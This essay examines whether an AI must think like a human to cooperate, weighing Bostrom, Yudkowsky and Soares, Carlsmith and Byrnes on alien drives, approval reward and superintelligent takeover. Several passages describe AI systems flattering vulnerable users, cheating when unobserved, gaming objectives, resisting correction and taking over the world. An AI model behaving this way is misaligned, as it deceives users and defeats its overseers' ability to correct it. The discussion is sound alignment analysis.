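# Must an AI think like a human to cooperate with humans?

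## The question and the terms it depends on

Philosophers and researchers who write about AI risk disagree over whether an AI must resemble humans to cooperate with them. Some hold that an AI is dangerous because its mind works differently from a human mind. Others hold that only its aims matter, and point out that many people who think much like everyone else are still enemies of their own society. The answer affects what developers should work on, because making an AI more human-like is different from giving it good aims.

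Two commenters had a short version of this dispute under the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), which considers AIs as a new kind of creature that humans are about to meet. The first argued that all biological creatures, however strange, have been shaped by the same needs, for food, company and reproduction, and by the fear of death. An AI can imitate the resulting behavior without being under the same pressures, above all the pressure to get along with others, so it might turn out more hostile than any alien. The second replied that shared needs do not stop a bear or a chimpanzee from killing you, and that an AI could be perfectly human and far more dangerous than Hitler, because altruism is mostly independent of whether a mind is human or alien. The first conceded that shared needs guarantee nothing, but said they narrow the range of things a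 creature is likely to want, which leaves some hope of peaceful contact. For example, a bear might spare you if you could tell it that doing so would bring it tastier food.

The two commenters were arguing about slightly different claims. Hitler is a good counterexample to the idea that being human makes a mind safe, but the first commenter did not believe that. They also meant different things by "human". The worry about missing social pressures concerns what an AI wants. The reply relied partly on the fact that developers train AI systems on the products of human thought, which should make them far more human than alien.

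### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, developers give it an enormous body of text, most of it written by humans, and have it predict each fragment of a word from the fragments before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments slightly more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of human writing, including love letters and scams. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn this model into a usable assistant. They usually start by training it to imitate sample conversations in which an assistant answers well. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a human rater or an automatic check scores them,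 and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Whereas pre-training favours what a person would have written, reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including solutions that no person would have thought of.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, emphasized imitation in an interview that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Karpathy said that developers are "training by imitation of humans" rather than running evolution, and that the result is closer to a ghost than to an animal. In *The space of minds* he puts more weight on the pressures that shape the model. Commercial development selects language models for solving the user's problem or getting the upvote, whereas evolution selected animals for survival. The commenter who worried about missing social pressures expected imitation to matter less over time and future systems to be built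 around a planning component closer to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, than to a text predictor.

### Four things "human-like" can mean

The word covers at least four kinds of resemblance, and a mind can have one without the others.

"Thinking like a human" can refer to how a mind acquires its abilities. A child learns continuously, with a body, among other people. A language model learns by gradient descent on text and afterwards, as Karpathy notes, starts each session from the same fixed weights. It still writes fluent human prose, so its behaviour can be human-like even though its learning method is not.

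Thinking like a human can mean having human-like concepts, which are the way a mind sorts the world into things and kinds. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a system might reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human representations. They borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr between the problem a system solves, the representations and processes it uses, and the physical machinery that carries them out. A system can resemble a human at one of these levels without resembling one at the others.

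Drives are separate from both learning and concepts. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he does not care at all about those that fall on a future Tuesday. This man presumably learned as other people do and has their concepts, but one of his drives is different. Bostrom also suggests that an alien from a social species might have some humanlike drives, such as in-group loyalty and resentment of free-riders, despite a wholly separate history.

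Last, an AI could be like a human in its pattern of behaviour. Ying and colleagues say a human-like system should share people's mistakes as well as their right answers, hesitate where they hesitate, and give answers that vary as answers vary across a population. A human-level system only has to perform as well as people do. When they gave 117 people questions from nine standard AI tests, mostly about social and moral judgment, the participants agreed with the official answer on average 69.7% of the time. A machine with a perfect score on those tests would therefore behave less like a person than one that scored about 70% and missed the questions people miss.

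Similar behaviour is also the kind of likeness most easily mistaken for another kind. Carlsmith expects AIs to be "wearing human costumes", because developers will have trained them to seem human-like and because the AIs may have incentives to seem more human-like than they are. A model can write a tender letter without tenderness playing any part in producing it. So both commenters could be right, since an AI might be close to us in concepts and behaviour but lack the drives that make most people tolerable to be around.

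### Cooperation, obedience and harmlessness

Cooperation means acting so that both sides do better than they would in conflict or alone, even when one side could gain more by defecting, which means taking the benefit and leaving the other side with the burden. This last condition matters most because almost anything will go along with others while it has no better option.

Cooperation differs from obedience. An obedient system does what the person in charge tells it to do, even if that means defrauding a third party, whereas a cooperative agent might refuse. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that developers should aim, roughly, for AI systems that follow instructions in safe ways, and should mostly avoid giving them long-term goals of their own. He thinks this approach can work despite a good deal of error in the system's motives, even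 if those motives are alien. His argument does not automatically extend to a partner that is free to act on its own judgment.

Something can also be harmless without cooperating, like a thermostat or a creature too weak to hurt anyone. A mind's record of doing no damage is weak evidence of what it would do with more strength or a better opportunity.

### What a single case can prove

Most of the argument over likeness proceeds by example, so it helps to sort the examples.

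| | Cooperative | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Like us** | Two strangers who keep a bargain that neither could enforce | Hitler |
| **Unlike us** | The octopus that befriended Craig Foster (doubtful, see below) | The grizzly that killed Timothy Treadwell |

Both animals come from documentaries that Carlsmith retells. Foster, a filmmaker, dived every day in a kelp forest off South Africa until a wild octopus began riding on his hand and resting on his chest. Treadwell, an environmental activist, spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray or fence his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. "Hostile" has to be read broadly here, because Werner Herzog, who directed the film about Treadwell, saw only "a half-bored interest in food" in the bears' faces, not hatred.

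The example of a hostile human refutes the claim that likeness is sufficient for cooperation, but not the claim that it is necessary. Someone who believes that only human-like minds can cooperate can accept that many of them don't. Refuting necessity requires a case from the lower left of the table, a mind unlike ours that cooperates even when it could gain by defecting. The other two cells bear on weaker claims. The bear refutes the idea that a strange creature will be friendly as long as one approaches it with love, which one of the men who cleaned up the site thought was more or less Treadwell's view. The strangers who keep their bargain show that human-like minds can cooperate, which nobody denies.

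The lower left cell is the hard one to fill. Carlsmith himself remarks that Foster had relatively little to fear from the octopus, since he was the stronger party. The octopus's behaviour shows trust, perhaps something like friendship, but she could never have gained by turning on him. Language models are another candidate. *speaking with ghosts*, by lnebres, quotes a passage in which Karpathy thinks it quite possible that they will stay permanently "un-animal-like, but still incredibly helpful". But helpfulness may be no more than obedience, and it does not show what such a system would do if it could gain by defecting.

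A case's place in the table also depends on which kind of likeness is meant. The table classes a bear as unlike us, which is right if we compare concepts; it shares no language with us. But a bear also eats and avoids injury, so its more basic drives are rather like ours. If we compare those instead, the bear belongs one row up, with Hitler, as evidence that likeness is not sufficient for cooperation. The commenter who brought up the bear used it this way.

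There is a third claim, the one the first commenter fell back on: likeness is neither sufficient nor necessary, but it changes the odds. Written out, it is

P(cooperates | like us) > P(cooperates | unlike us),

or in words, a mind that is like us is more likely to cooperate than one that is not. No single case can refute this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 in 100 human-like minds cooperate and 40 in 100 unlike minds do. Then a tyrant is one of the five and a gentle octopus one of the forty, and the claim survives both. Only rates can count against it, and rates need many cases from each row. For powerful minds unlike our own there are hardly any cases at all. Even a well-established difference in rates would leave it open which of the four kinds of likeness was responsible, or whether the cause was something that merely tends to accompany likeness, such as the fact that most humans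 are about equally strong.

### The space of possible minds

Odds also depend on which minds we count, and that choice is not obvious. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that researchers study the space of possible minds, in a paper that Philip Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with and without minds, and instead compare systems by what each can and cannot do. He wrote that the space is "not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy", and he expected it to have many discontinuities. "Like us or unlike us" is therefore a simplification, because a mind can resemble ours in some ways and differ greatly in others. The space is very large. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in it the animals that have evolved on earth, those that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrials,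 and every AI that anyone might build.

Bostrom places all human minds in a small, fairly tight cluster within this space. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill look like opposites to us because we measure personality on a scale fitted to humans. Intuition works well inside the cluster. LessWrong's *Mind design space* notes that you can assume a person you have never met has the standard senses, speaks a language, and knows happiness and anger. In this debate, an alien mind is one whose concepts or drives differ so much from human ones that such assumptions lead to bad predictions about it.

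Eliezer Yudkowsky co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that machine learning would give a superintelligence alien motives that would be fatal to humanity. His earlier paper *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) argues that the number of possible minds is a reason to distrust generalizations about them. Even if we count only the minds that a trillion bits can specify, there are up to two to the power of a trillion of them. A claim that all minds do X has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky therefore distrusts any sentence that begins "AIs will". His argument gives reason to doubt both that every sufficiently intelligent mind will be kind and that every alien mind will be hostile.

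The argument does not establish how likely an AI is to think like a human, because developers will build particular systems by particular methods rather than draw one at random from the space of possible minds. A commenter under MinibearRex's 2012 repost of Yudkowsky's essay asked about this smaller set, the AIs that people could practically invent in the near term. Whether that set lies close to the human cluster depends on training and cannot be inferred from the size of the whole space.

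### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He reasons that a search for effective plans can serve any goal, so skill at the search does not determine the goal. A brilliant machine could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

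Bostrom gives several replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and want to do it. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, an agent that knew what was right would also need a desire to do it. If Hume was wrong, the agent might still have other desires strong enough to override what it knew. And even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This last reply depends partly on defining "intelligence" to exclude moral insight. That seems fair when the purpose is to predict what a capable system will do, because a system can be effective without such insight.

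The commenter who mentioned Hitler applied Bostrom's word "orthogonal" to a different pair of things. Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence and goals, while the commenter's is about altruism and whether a mind is human or alien. A reader can accept Bostrom's thesis and reject the commenter's, because human drives might well lead a mind to care about others even if intelligence by itself does not.

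The thesis is also about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal would be easy in practice. On likelihood, he writes elsewhere in the paper that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. He wrote that in 2012, before developers trained large models on most of what people have put online. He also wrote that an AI might come to have human motives if it were copied directly from a human brain, but warned that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The commenter who expected AI to be more human than alien thought that training on human text comes close to such a copy. That may be true for concepts and behaviour. The orthogonality thesis leaves open the empirical question of whether training also passes on human drives, or only the writing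 that those drives led people to produce.

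## The view that a mind unlike ours is dangerous for that reason

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think that training on human text passes on the writing without the drives, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of getting what it wanted instead. Carlsmith doubts this conclusion. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* he reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

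1. Methods like today's produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What an AI with such drives most wants is a world that humans would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world and get what it most wants.

If all three are true, building a superintelligence with methods like today's leads to a worthless world. Only the claims about drives depend on the AI's mind being unlike ours. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for expecting a takeover applies about equally to an AI with perfect long-term values, which would do something better with the world after taking over.

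### How ordinary training could produce strange drives

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from the owner. Any of these drives would produce a red barn, so training would reward them all equally, and the AI would probably end up with a mixture. Its behaviour would reveal these drives only when circumstances changed, for example if it became smart enough to get approving looks in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares think the friendliness of current chatbots is similarly a balance of many forces inside the system, which could shift if the system became more intelligent or had more control over its surroundings.

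*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, gives flattery as a real-life example. It notes that the training data fits "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes people say you're helpful" equally well. Some chatbots learned to flatter, and kept doing it with users at risk of psychosis. This is good evidence that behaving well in training doesn't establish what a system's drives are. It is weaker evidence that those drives will be strange, because wanting approval is a very human drive.

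*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that an AI's mind may be very unlike ours. Humans explore partly because we enjoy finding things out, but a mind could instead explore by calculating how useful a piece of information is likely to be. The chess program Stockfish already beats the best human players without enjoying it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a mind that wants 200 things, none of them human-like, such as an unfamiliar kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. It combines these into a score and takes the action with the highest expected score. You couldn't persuade it to become curious by telling it how pleasant curiosity feels, because pleasure isn't one of the 200 things. Similarly, you would refuse a pill that made you care about tiny titanium cubes above all else, even though you would be glad afterwards that you had taken it.

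They also imagine a superintelligence that wants only tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying recipes, then turn every other galaxy it could reach into the best one. It would know that a human would find this boring, and it wouldn't care. They don't expect a real AI to want cheesecake, but the example shows what they mean by a worthless future, in which the AI fully achieves its goal and nothing we value is left.

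One might hope that an AI would be satisfied with less and leave us the rest. In a passage from the book that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that in a huge mix of preferences at least one is likely to be open-ended, so the AI could always do a little better with more matter and energy. This depends heavily on how many drives there are. If each of n drives has a probability p of being open-ended, independently of the others, then

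P(at least one is open-ended) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were 2%, for illustration, the probability would be about 98% for a mind with 200 drives and about 6% for a mind with three. Carlsmith objects that an AI could have strange drives without having many, for instance if it cared only about some odd version of reward. He also thinks other motives could outweigh an open-ended one.

### Kindness as an accident of human history

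Most people care about others to some extent. If social life or intelligence made this more or less inevitable, we could expect an AI to care too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Human Values Are Contingent* that humans came to care about others by accident.

Our ancestors needed to work out who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but our ancestors could use their own as a template, guessing what others would do by imagining being in their place. This imagining was never fully separate from their own feelings, which is why you might wince when somebody drops a rock on their toe. This account is a guess, and the real story is probably more complicated. An AI can't take the same shortcut because it doesn't start with a body or brain like ours, so it has to learn from scratch how humans work.

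Even aliens that evolved might not be kind. Suppose a species became good at mathematics before it started living in large groups. Evolution might have given its members exact kinship instincts that distinguished a relative who shared 50% of their ancestry from one who shared 12.5%. They might form alliances based only on shared genes or explicit mutual understanding, and never develop the general fellow-feeling that humans can extend to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would be "saddened, not shocked" to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They still think such care is much more likely in aliens than in an AI.

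This example counts against the idea that cooperation requires a human-like mind. The aliens form alliances, so they can cooperate with partners who have something to offer, but they have no reason to be good to anyone who is of no use to them. General kindness may depend on an unusual history even if cooperation does not, and humans would need that kindness mainly if an AI became powerful enough to manage without them.

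Human values also depend on accidents of culture. The authors think that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, played a real part in ending most slavery, and they are unsure whether it would have ended otherwise. They also reject the suggestion that we could raise an AI like a child, because culture shaped human values by acting on human brains, and a different kind of mind would have reacted differently.

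Yudkowsky and Soares do accept that developers could in principle deliberately give an AI kindness, or any number of other human-like values, if they knew how. They argue that nobody knows how, and that training on human text doesn't solve the problem.

*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar. She might become very good at acting drunk, but she wouldn't become drunk. Being drunk would make her worse at the job, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Likewise, a model that predicts millions of writers doesn't need to become like any of them. If a company trained a model to speak movingly about a shared future for humans and AIs, the authors say they might cry, but the speech would still be a performance.

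This is a good reply to anyone who infers feelings directly from words, but it is less convincing about a model's aims. The actress had a personality before she walked into the bar, so we know that someone with her own aims is behind the act. A model's weights start out random, and whatever aims it has come from training. Developers also reward an assistant for playing roughly the same character across conversations, which differs from predicting a roomful of different people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who thinks the inside comes to resemble the outside needs a further argument. That seems fair, but anyone who thinks the inside is alien needs one too.

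### The comparison with evolution

People who hold this view like to cite natural selection as evidence that training misses its target. Natural selection favoured whichever genes left the most copies, yet most people don't try to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. We want things like sweet food and companionship, which used to go along with having surviving children, and we still want them when they no longer do. Sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring, but very few were interested.

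Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an informal online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for a dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children born next year. About 49% of the more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to turning down 21,739 children, because a person has 46 chromosomes. But a parent passes on only 23 to each child, so the equivalent is about 43,000 children, which makes the refusals more striking. When the price went up to $10,000, only 30% accepted. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

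They attribute the mismatch to the order in which abilities evolved. A squirrel hoards nuts because it wants to hoard nuts. Hoarding them as part of a plan to have descendants would require it to understand winter, food and mating, but its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any squirrel could understand such things. An instinct for hoarding was much more likely to evolve than the ability to plan.

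Carlsmith thinks AI training differs from evolution on this point. Natural selection couldn't have given humans a motive to pursue genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it until recently. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are during pre-training, before developers start rewarding it for them, so a motive can attach to the concept itself. This is a serious objection because it undercuts Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of why evolution didn't produce that motive in humans. But Carlsmith acknowledges that a model can know what honesty is without being honest. A model that understands what it means to be helpful also understands what it means to seem helpful, and users' ratings can reward either.

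Other critics dispute the comparison. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can watch each litter and breed from the gentle ones, whereas nobody was checking early humans' reasons for having children. But a breeder also sees only behaviour, and may not know why a dog is gentle.

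Another problem, raised in *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, is that gradient descent looks more like learning than like evolution. Natural selection shaped the brain's layout and learning rules, and the brain then adjusts its own connections during life. Gradient descent likewise adjusts the connections of a network whose layout the developers have already chosen. Pope makes a related point in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (a sharp left turn is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its good behaviour doesn't survive). In other animals, death wipes out whatever each generation has learned, so evolution can pass information on only by changing genes.

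If training is like a lifetime of learning, the relevant evidence is how people's desires relate to what their experience rewarded. On that view, people like ice cream because eating it was rewarding, and developers can keep an AI from acquiring unwanted desires by not rewarding behaviour they don't want. The flattering chatbots show that this is harder than it sounds. Evolution proves that strong selection for one thing can produce minds that want another. But it is a single case of a rather different process, so it is weak evidence of how often or how badly AI training will go wrong in the same way.

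### Why an unfamiliar mind is hard to predict

A mind might also be dangerous because nobody can predict what it will do, whether or not its drives are bad. People predict each other by using their own minds as a template, a habit that Yudkowsky and Soares credit with producing empathy. A coffee cup means much the same to you as it does to me, so when you reach for one, I have a good idea of what you'll do next.

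Goals work the same way. If you tell me you are going to the shop, I can imagine having that goal alongside my own beliefs, habits and scruples, so I know without asking that you won't run over a cyclist to get there faster. A mind built differently would combine the same goal with different beliefs and habits, and might act in ways that would never occur to me.

If a mind were so unlike ours that we couldn't imagine ourselves in its place, we would have to rely on its past behaviour to predict what it would do. That works well as long as circumstances stay the same, but it can fail when the mind becomes more capable or has new options, because we have noticed a pattern without knowing what produces it. With another person we can at least imagine ourselves in the new situation, although people still misjudge how their friends will behave after coming into money.

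Carlsmith agrees that strangeness makes it harder to predict how an AI's motives will apply in a new case. He adds that knowing a system does something "just like humans do" is only one possible source of confidence, and that testing its behavior in unfamiliar situations can provide another. He also notes researchers who look inside current models often find concepts they recognize, though this evidence is biased because recognizable concepts are easier to find than alien ones.

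### A dilemma about human-level AI

One argument for this view is a dilemma about the first AI that can do almost everything a competent human can. If the AI works internally like a human, the argument goes, its abilities can grow very fast. If it doesn't, we will struggle to make it try to do what we would want on reflection.

To "work like a human" in the sense used here, a machine must share most of the mechanisms behind people's general abilities, and nobody yet understands the majority of those mechanisms. Getting angry, growing old or being slow at arithmetic isn't enough. Of the four kinds of likeness, this is closest to likeness in how a mind learns and forms concepts. The definition doesn't specify the machine's drives.

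The argument for fast growth is that a human-like mind running on a computer would escape many human limits. Suppose new ideas come from combining pairs of old ones. A mind with n ideas has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to try, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 499,500 for a thousand ideas to 1,999,000 for two thousand. Developers could also copy a useful habit of thought into ten thousand minds at once, and a mind that didn't age could learn from projects that take longer than a human career.

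This probably exaggerates the growth, because most combinations of ideas are useless and somebody still has to test the good ones, sometimes with slow physical experiments. More importantly, fast growth isn't harmful in itself. A human-like AI that cared about people could outgrow us quickly and remain kind. To conclude that it would be dangerous, we would also have to assume that its drives were bad to begin with or that growth would change them. An alien AI might grow just as fast, so speed is little reason to prefer either kind of mind.

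The argument about unlike minds is stronger, but it has exceptions. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author came up with it, and people who don't understand each other can still make enforceable contracts. We could also restrict an alien AI to work in which it has a long record. These approaches help less if we want it to act freely in new situations, which is where a highly capable AI would be most useful. The remaining option is to study the AI until we understand explicitly how it works. Nobody has managed this with the human mind, even though researchers can examine their own.

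The dilemma also leaves out mixed cases such as language models, which have picked up many human concepts despite learning very differently from humans. If sharing a mind's concepts is enough to predict it, such a system could be fairly easy to understand. But if we also need to share whatever turns those concepts into action, its human vocabulary could make it harder to predict, because we would recognize the words and wrongly assume that it acts on them as we do.

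### Bad drives and unpredictable drives

People arguing about alien minds often conflate the claim that such minds' drives would be bad for us with the claim that those drives would be hard to predict. Either can be true without the other. Carlsmith uses "human-like motivations" to mean motivations built from human-like concepts, and notes that a machine devoted to paperclips would have them if it understood paperclips as we do. We could easily guess that this machine would use a steelworks to make paperclips, even though its drive would be terrible for us.

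A commenter on the LessWrong post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* imagines humans meeting very alien minds and magically granting some of their wishes. The commenter guesses that we would have a hard time doing this in a way that turned out well by the aliens' own standards. The humans mean well, and any harm they do comes from misunderstanding the aliens. A well-meaning AI could misunderstand us in the same way. That seems less likely for a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which might understand us much better than we understand it.

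The two claims support different conclusions. If an AI is hard to predict, we have good reason not to treat its record in tests as proof that it will behave well with much more power, even if its drives later turn out to be fine. That justifies caution, but it doesn't show that everyone will die. That conclusion requires that the AI's drives favour a world without us, that it has the power to bring that world about, and that it has no stronger motive against doing so.

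Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI unlike us would be dangerous because too many different drives would let it perform well in training, and too few of them lead to a future that isn't catastrophic. This would be a strong argument if the result of training were more or less random, but it depends on which drives are easiest to learn, and a model that already has human concepts may learn some far more easily than others. We don't know how much this helps, so we can't infer from the number of possible drives that disaster is nearly certain, as the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests.

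The distinction also affects what developers should do. Giving an AI more human-like concepts should help if the problem is prediction. It won't help if the problem is bad drives, because the paperclip machine already has human-like concepts and would need different drives.

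## The view that human social drives are the part that matters

The paperclip machine could understand people perfectly and still have no reason to spare them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, thinks such a machine would lack a few innate social drives, and that these are the part of human nature an AI needs to live with us. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he sees no use in giving an AI lust, loneliness or a love of play, and would prefer to leave out teenage angst. But he thinks an AI needs something that makes people's feelings matter to it. Byrnes expects developers to leave this out, so he is about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. They think training will fill an AI with strange drives, while he thinks even ordinary goals become dangerous in a mind without social drives.

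### How imagined approval becomes a reward

Byrnes describes the brain as a learning system with a built-in reward function, a rule that scores what is happening as good or bad. Pain scores badly, eating when hungry scores well, and the function has dozens of other entries. The brain learns which thoughts and actions lead to reward and comes to favour them.

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025) describes a human social drive that Byrnes calls "approval reward". Suppose you and your friend Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. You feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems annoyed, so you come to want her to like you and what you are doing. The reward then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes believes this happens to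 most people thousands of times a day. It makes them seek credit and status, but it also makes them proud of following social norms when nobody is watching. A related drive, "sympathy reward", makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy even if the friend isn't thinking about you. He hypothesizes that both drives come from a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, and he calls his account a sketch.

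A human's reward function has access to the human's own thoughts, so planning something mean can feel bad before you have done anything, even if nobody else knows about the plan. Ordinary reward signals respond only to what the trainer sees. If you trained a robot by secretly pressing a reward button whenever you noticed it following the rules, Byrnes thinks it would come to want you to notice it following them, rather than become proud of following them. That would leave it free to break the rules when you aren't looking.

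Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters for cooperation. Suppose an agent could gain G by cheating someone, has a probability p of getting caught, and would lose C if that happened. If it cares only about these consequences, it cheats whenever

G > pC.

If it also feels an amount of shame S whether or not anyone finds out, it cheats only when

G > pC + S.

As the agent gets better at hiding what it does, p, its chance of being caught, falls towards zero. An agent without shame will then cheat for any gain, while one that feels shame S at cheating will still turn down any gain smaller than S. An agent that could gain by defecting will therefore keep cooperating only if it has S or something like it.

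### Six intuitions that may depend on approval

Byrnes uses approval reward to explain why people who expect ruthless AI are so baffled by people who disagree, and vice versa. He lists six intuitions that come naturally to humans but that he thinks would be wrong about an AI without approval reward.

Most people think it is normal, and often good, for their values to change over the years. But an agent that only wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal until it succeeds, because a future self with other interests would abandon the work. Byrnes thinks humans don't protect their goals this way because what we want to want depends mostly on what would impress our friends and idols, who may well admire people who grow. He explains our distinction between desires and mere urges in the same way. You can crave candy and wish you didn't, or hate homework and wish you liked it. An AI without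 approval reward might be torn between two goals, but he wouldn't expect it to dismiss one of them as a mere urge.

Helpfulness and deference also feel natural to us. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks a normal person trying to help some creatures would change tactics if the creatures really disliked the help. An AI that wanted only a certain result for them might treat their dislike as an obstacle. For the same reason, Byrnes doesn't expect an AI without the drive to be naturally corrigible (willing to let people correct it or shut it down).

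The intuition about planning is less obvious. An 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor has never been one, so past rewards from practicing medicine can't be why she goes to chemistry class. Byrnes thinks she goes because she feels proud of the plan now. Somebody saving up for a car probably enjoys telling friends about it, or imagining telling them. We are so used to these immediate social rewards that we distrust anyone who carries out a long plan without them. When some effective altruists took well-paid jobs to give the money away, outsiders tended to assume they really wanted the perks and status. Byrnes expects a powerful AI, by contrast, to make decisions mainly by pursuing distant results directly.

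We also expect norms and institutions to hold up more or less by themselves. Byrnes attributes this to the roughly 99% of people who want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, a point that grew out of an exchange with Matthew Barnett about law and property. For example, suppose that convicting a corrupt official takes an honest investigator, prosecutor and judge. If 99% of each are honest, all three will be honest about 97% of the time. If only half are, the figure drops to 12.5%. Byrnes expects that, by default, none of the AIs will want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake.

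Finally, most of us find it bizarre to treat other people like a car engine, a complicated mechanism to exploit. Byrnes thinks a mind without social drives would find this the obvious way to treat them.

The list shows how much approval reward could explain, but not that it is the right explanation. For example, someone saving for a car may be motivated by the pleasure of imagining the car, not by approval reward. A narrower version of the claim still seems plausible: people care what absent friends would think, and an AI that didn't care would surprise anyone who assumed it did.

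### The "ruthless sociopath" argument

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes argues that unless somebody invents techniques that don't exist yet, a superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever it stood to gain, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died.

He asks us to consider an AI that can run an innovative company for years, or invent a new field of science. An AI that picked its actions at random would essentially never manage this, so there must be some explanation of how it finds actions that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are available in practice. The AI could imitate people who already know what to do. Or it could have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. (In ethics, the word refers to a theory of right and wrong. Here it only describes how an agent chooses.)

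A search of this kind will use any means that work, so even harmless-sounding objectives tend to produce ruthless behavior. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging them. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes says anyone who built planning or reinforcement-learning systems before language models became dominant will have seen this, and he cites a 2020 DeepMind post on programs that gamed their objectives.

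Humans also plan for the future, yet most of us aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to the social instincts evolution gave us. AI programmers might give an AI similar instincts, but he thinks nobody knows how yet. He says only that a solution "probably exists", because to become nice, a human might need to grow up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed.

The weakest step is the claim that there are only two explanations. When a commenter questioned it, Byrnes said that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a reasonable bet, but it doesn't rule out mixtures of the two. Another commenter pointed out that a planning system directly maximises an internal score, not anything in the world, and that the score could be attached to a concept like loyalty or promise-keeping, but warned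 that a long enough search might find plans that score well on promise-keeping without keeping any promises. So consequentialism leaves an AI's goals open, but the search may exploit any flaw in how developers specify them.

### Why Byrnes exempts today's language models

Byrnes doesn't think current language models are ruthless. He believes they get nearly all of their abilities from imitating human text in pre-training, and the humans who wrote it mostly had approval reward, so the models behave to some extent as if they had it too. He answers "Beats me" when asked whether the models' kindness would last as they became more powerful, because he doesn't expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence.

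Byrnes thinks imitation will stop protecting us. If language models can never go far beyond what humans already know, developers will eventually build superintelligence some other way. If somebody finds a way to take language models further, he thinks it will have to involve consequentialism.

He explains this with a thought experiment. Humans in 30,000 BC had no textbooks, yet their descendants invented modern science without outside help. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make similar progress, they would need to keep writing new knowledge into their weights, and they would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects their mistakes to pile up until the system broke down. If they tested ideas against some objective, each century of updates would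 favour whatever served that objective, and the influence of human text would fade.

Some commenters think that human-like motives could survive this. One pointed out that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of training, and suggested that a system built on imitation might pursue goals in a human-like way. Another imagined an AI with the character of a good scientist or entrepreneur, ambitious but too principled to do anything very dangerous, and thought it more than 50% likely that this character would last if developers kept training it. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values.

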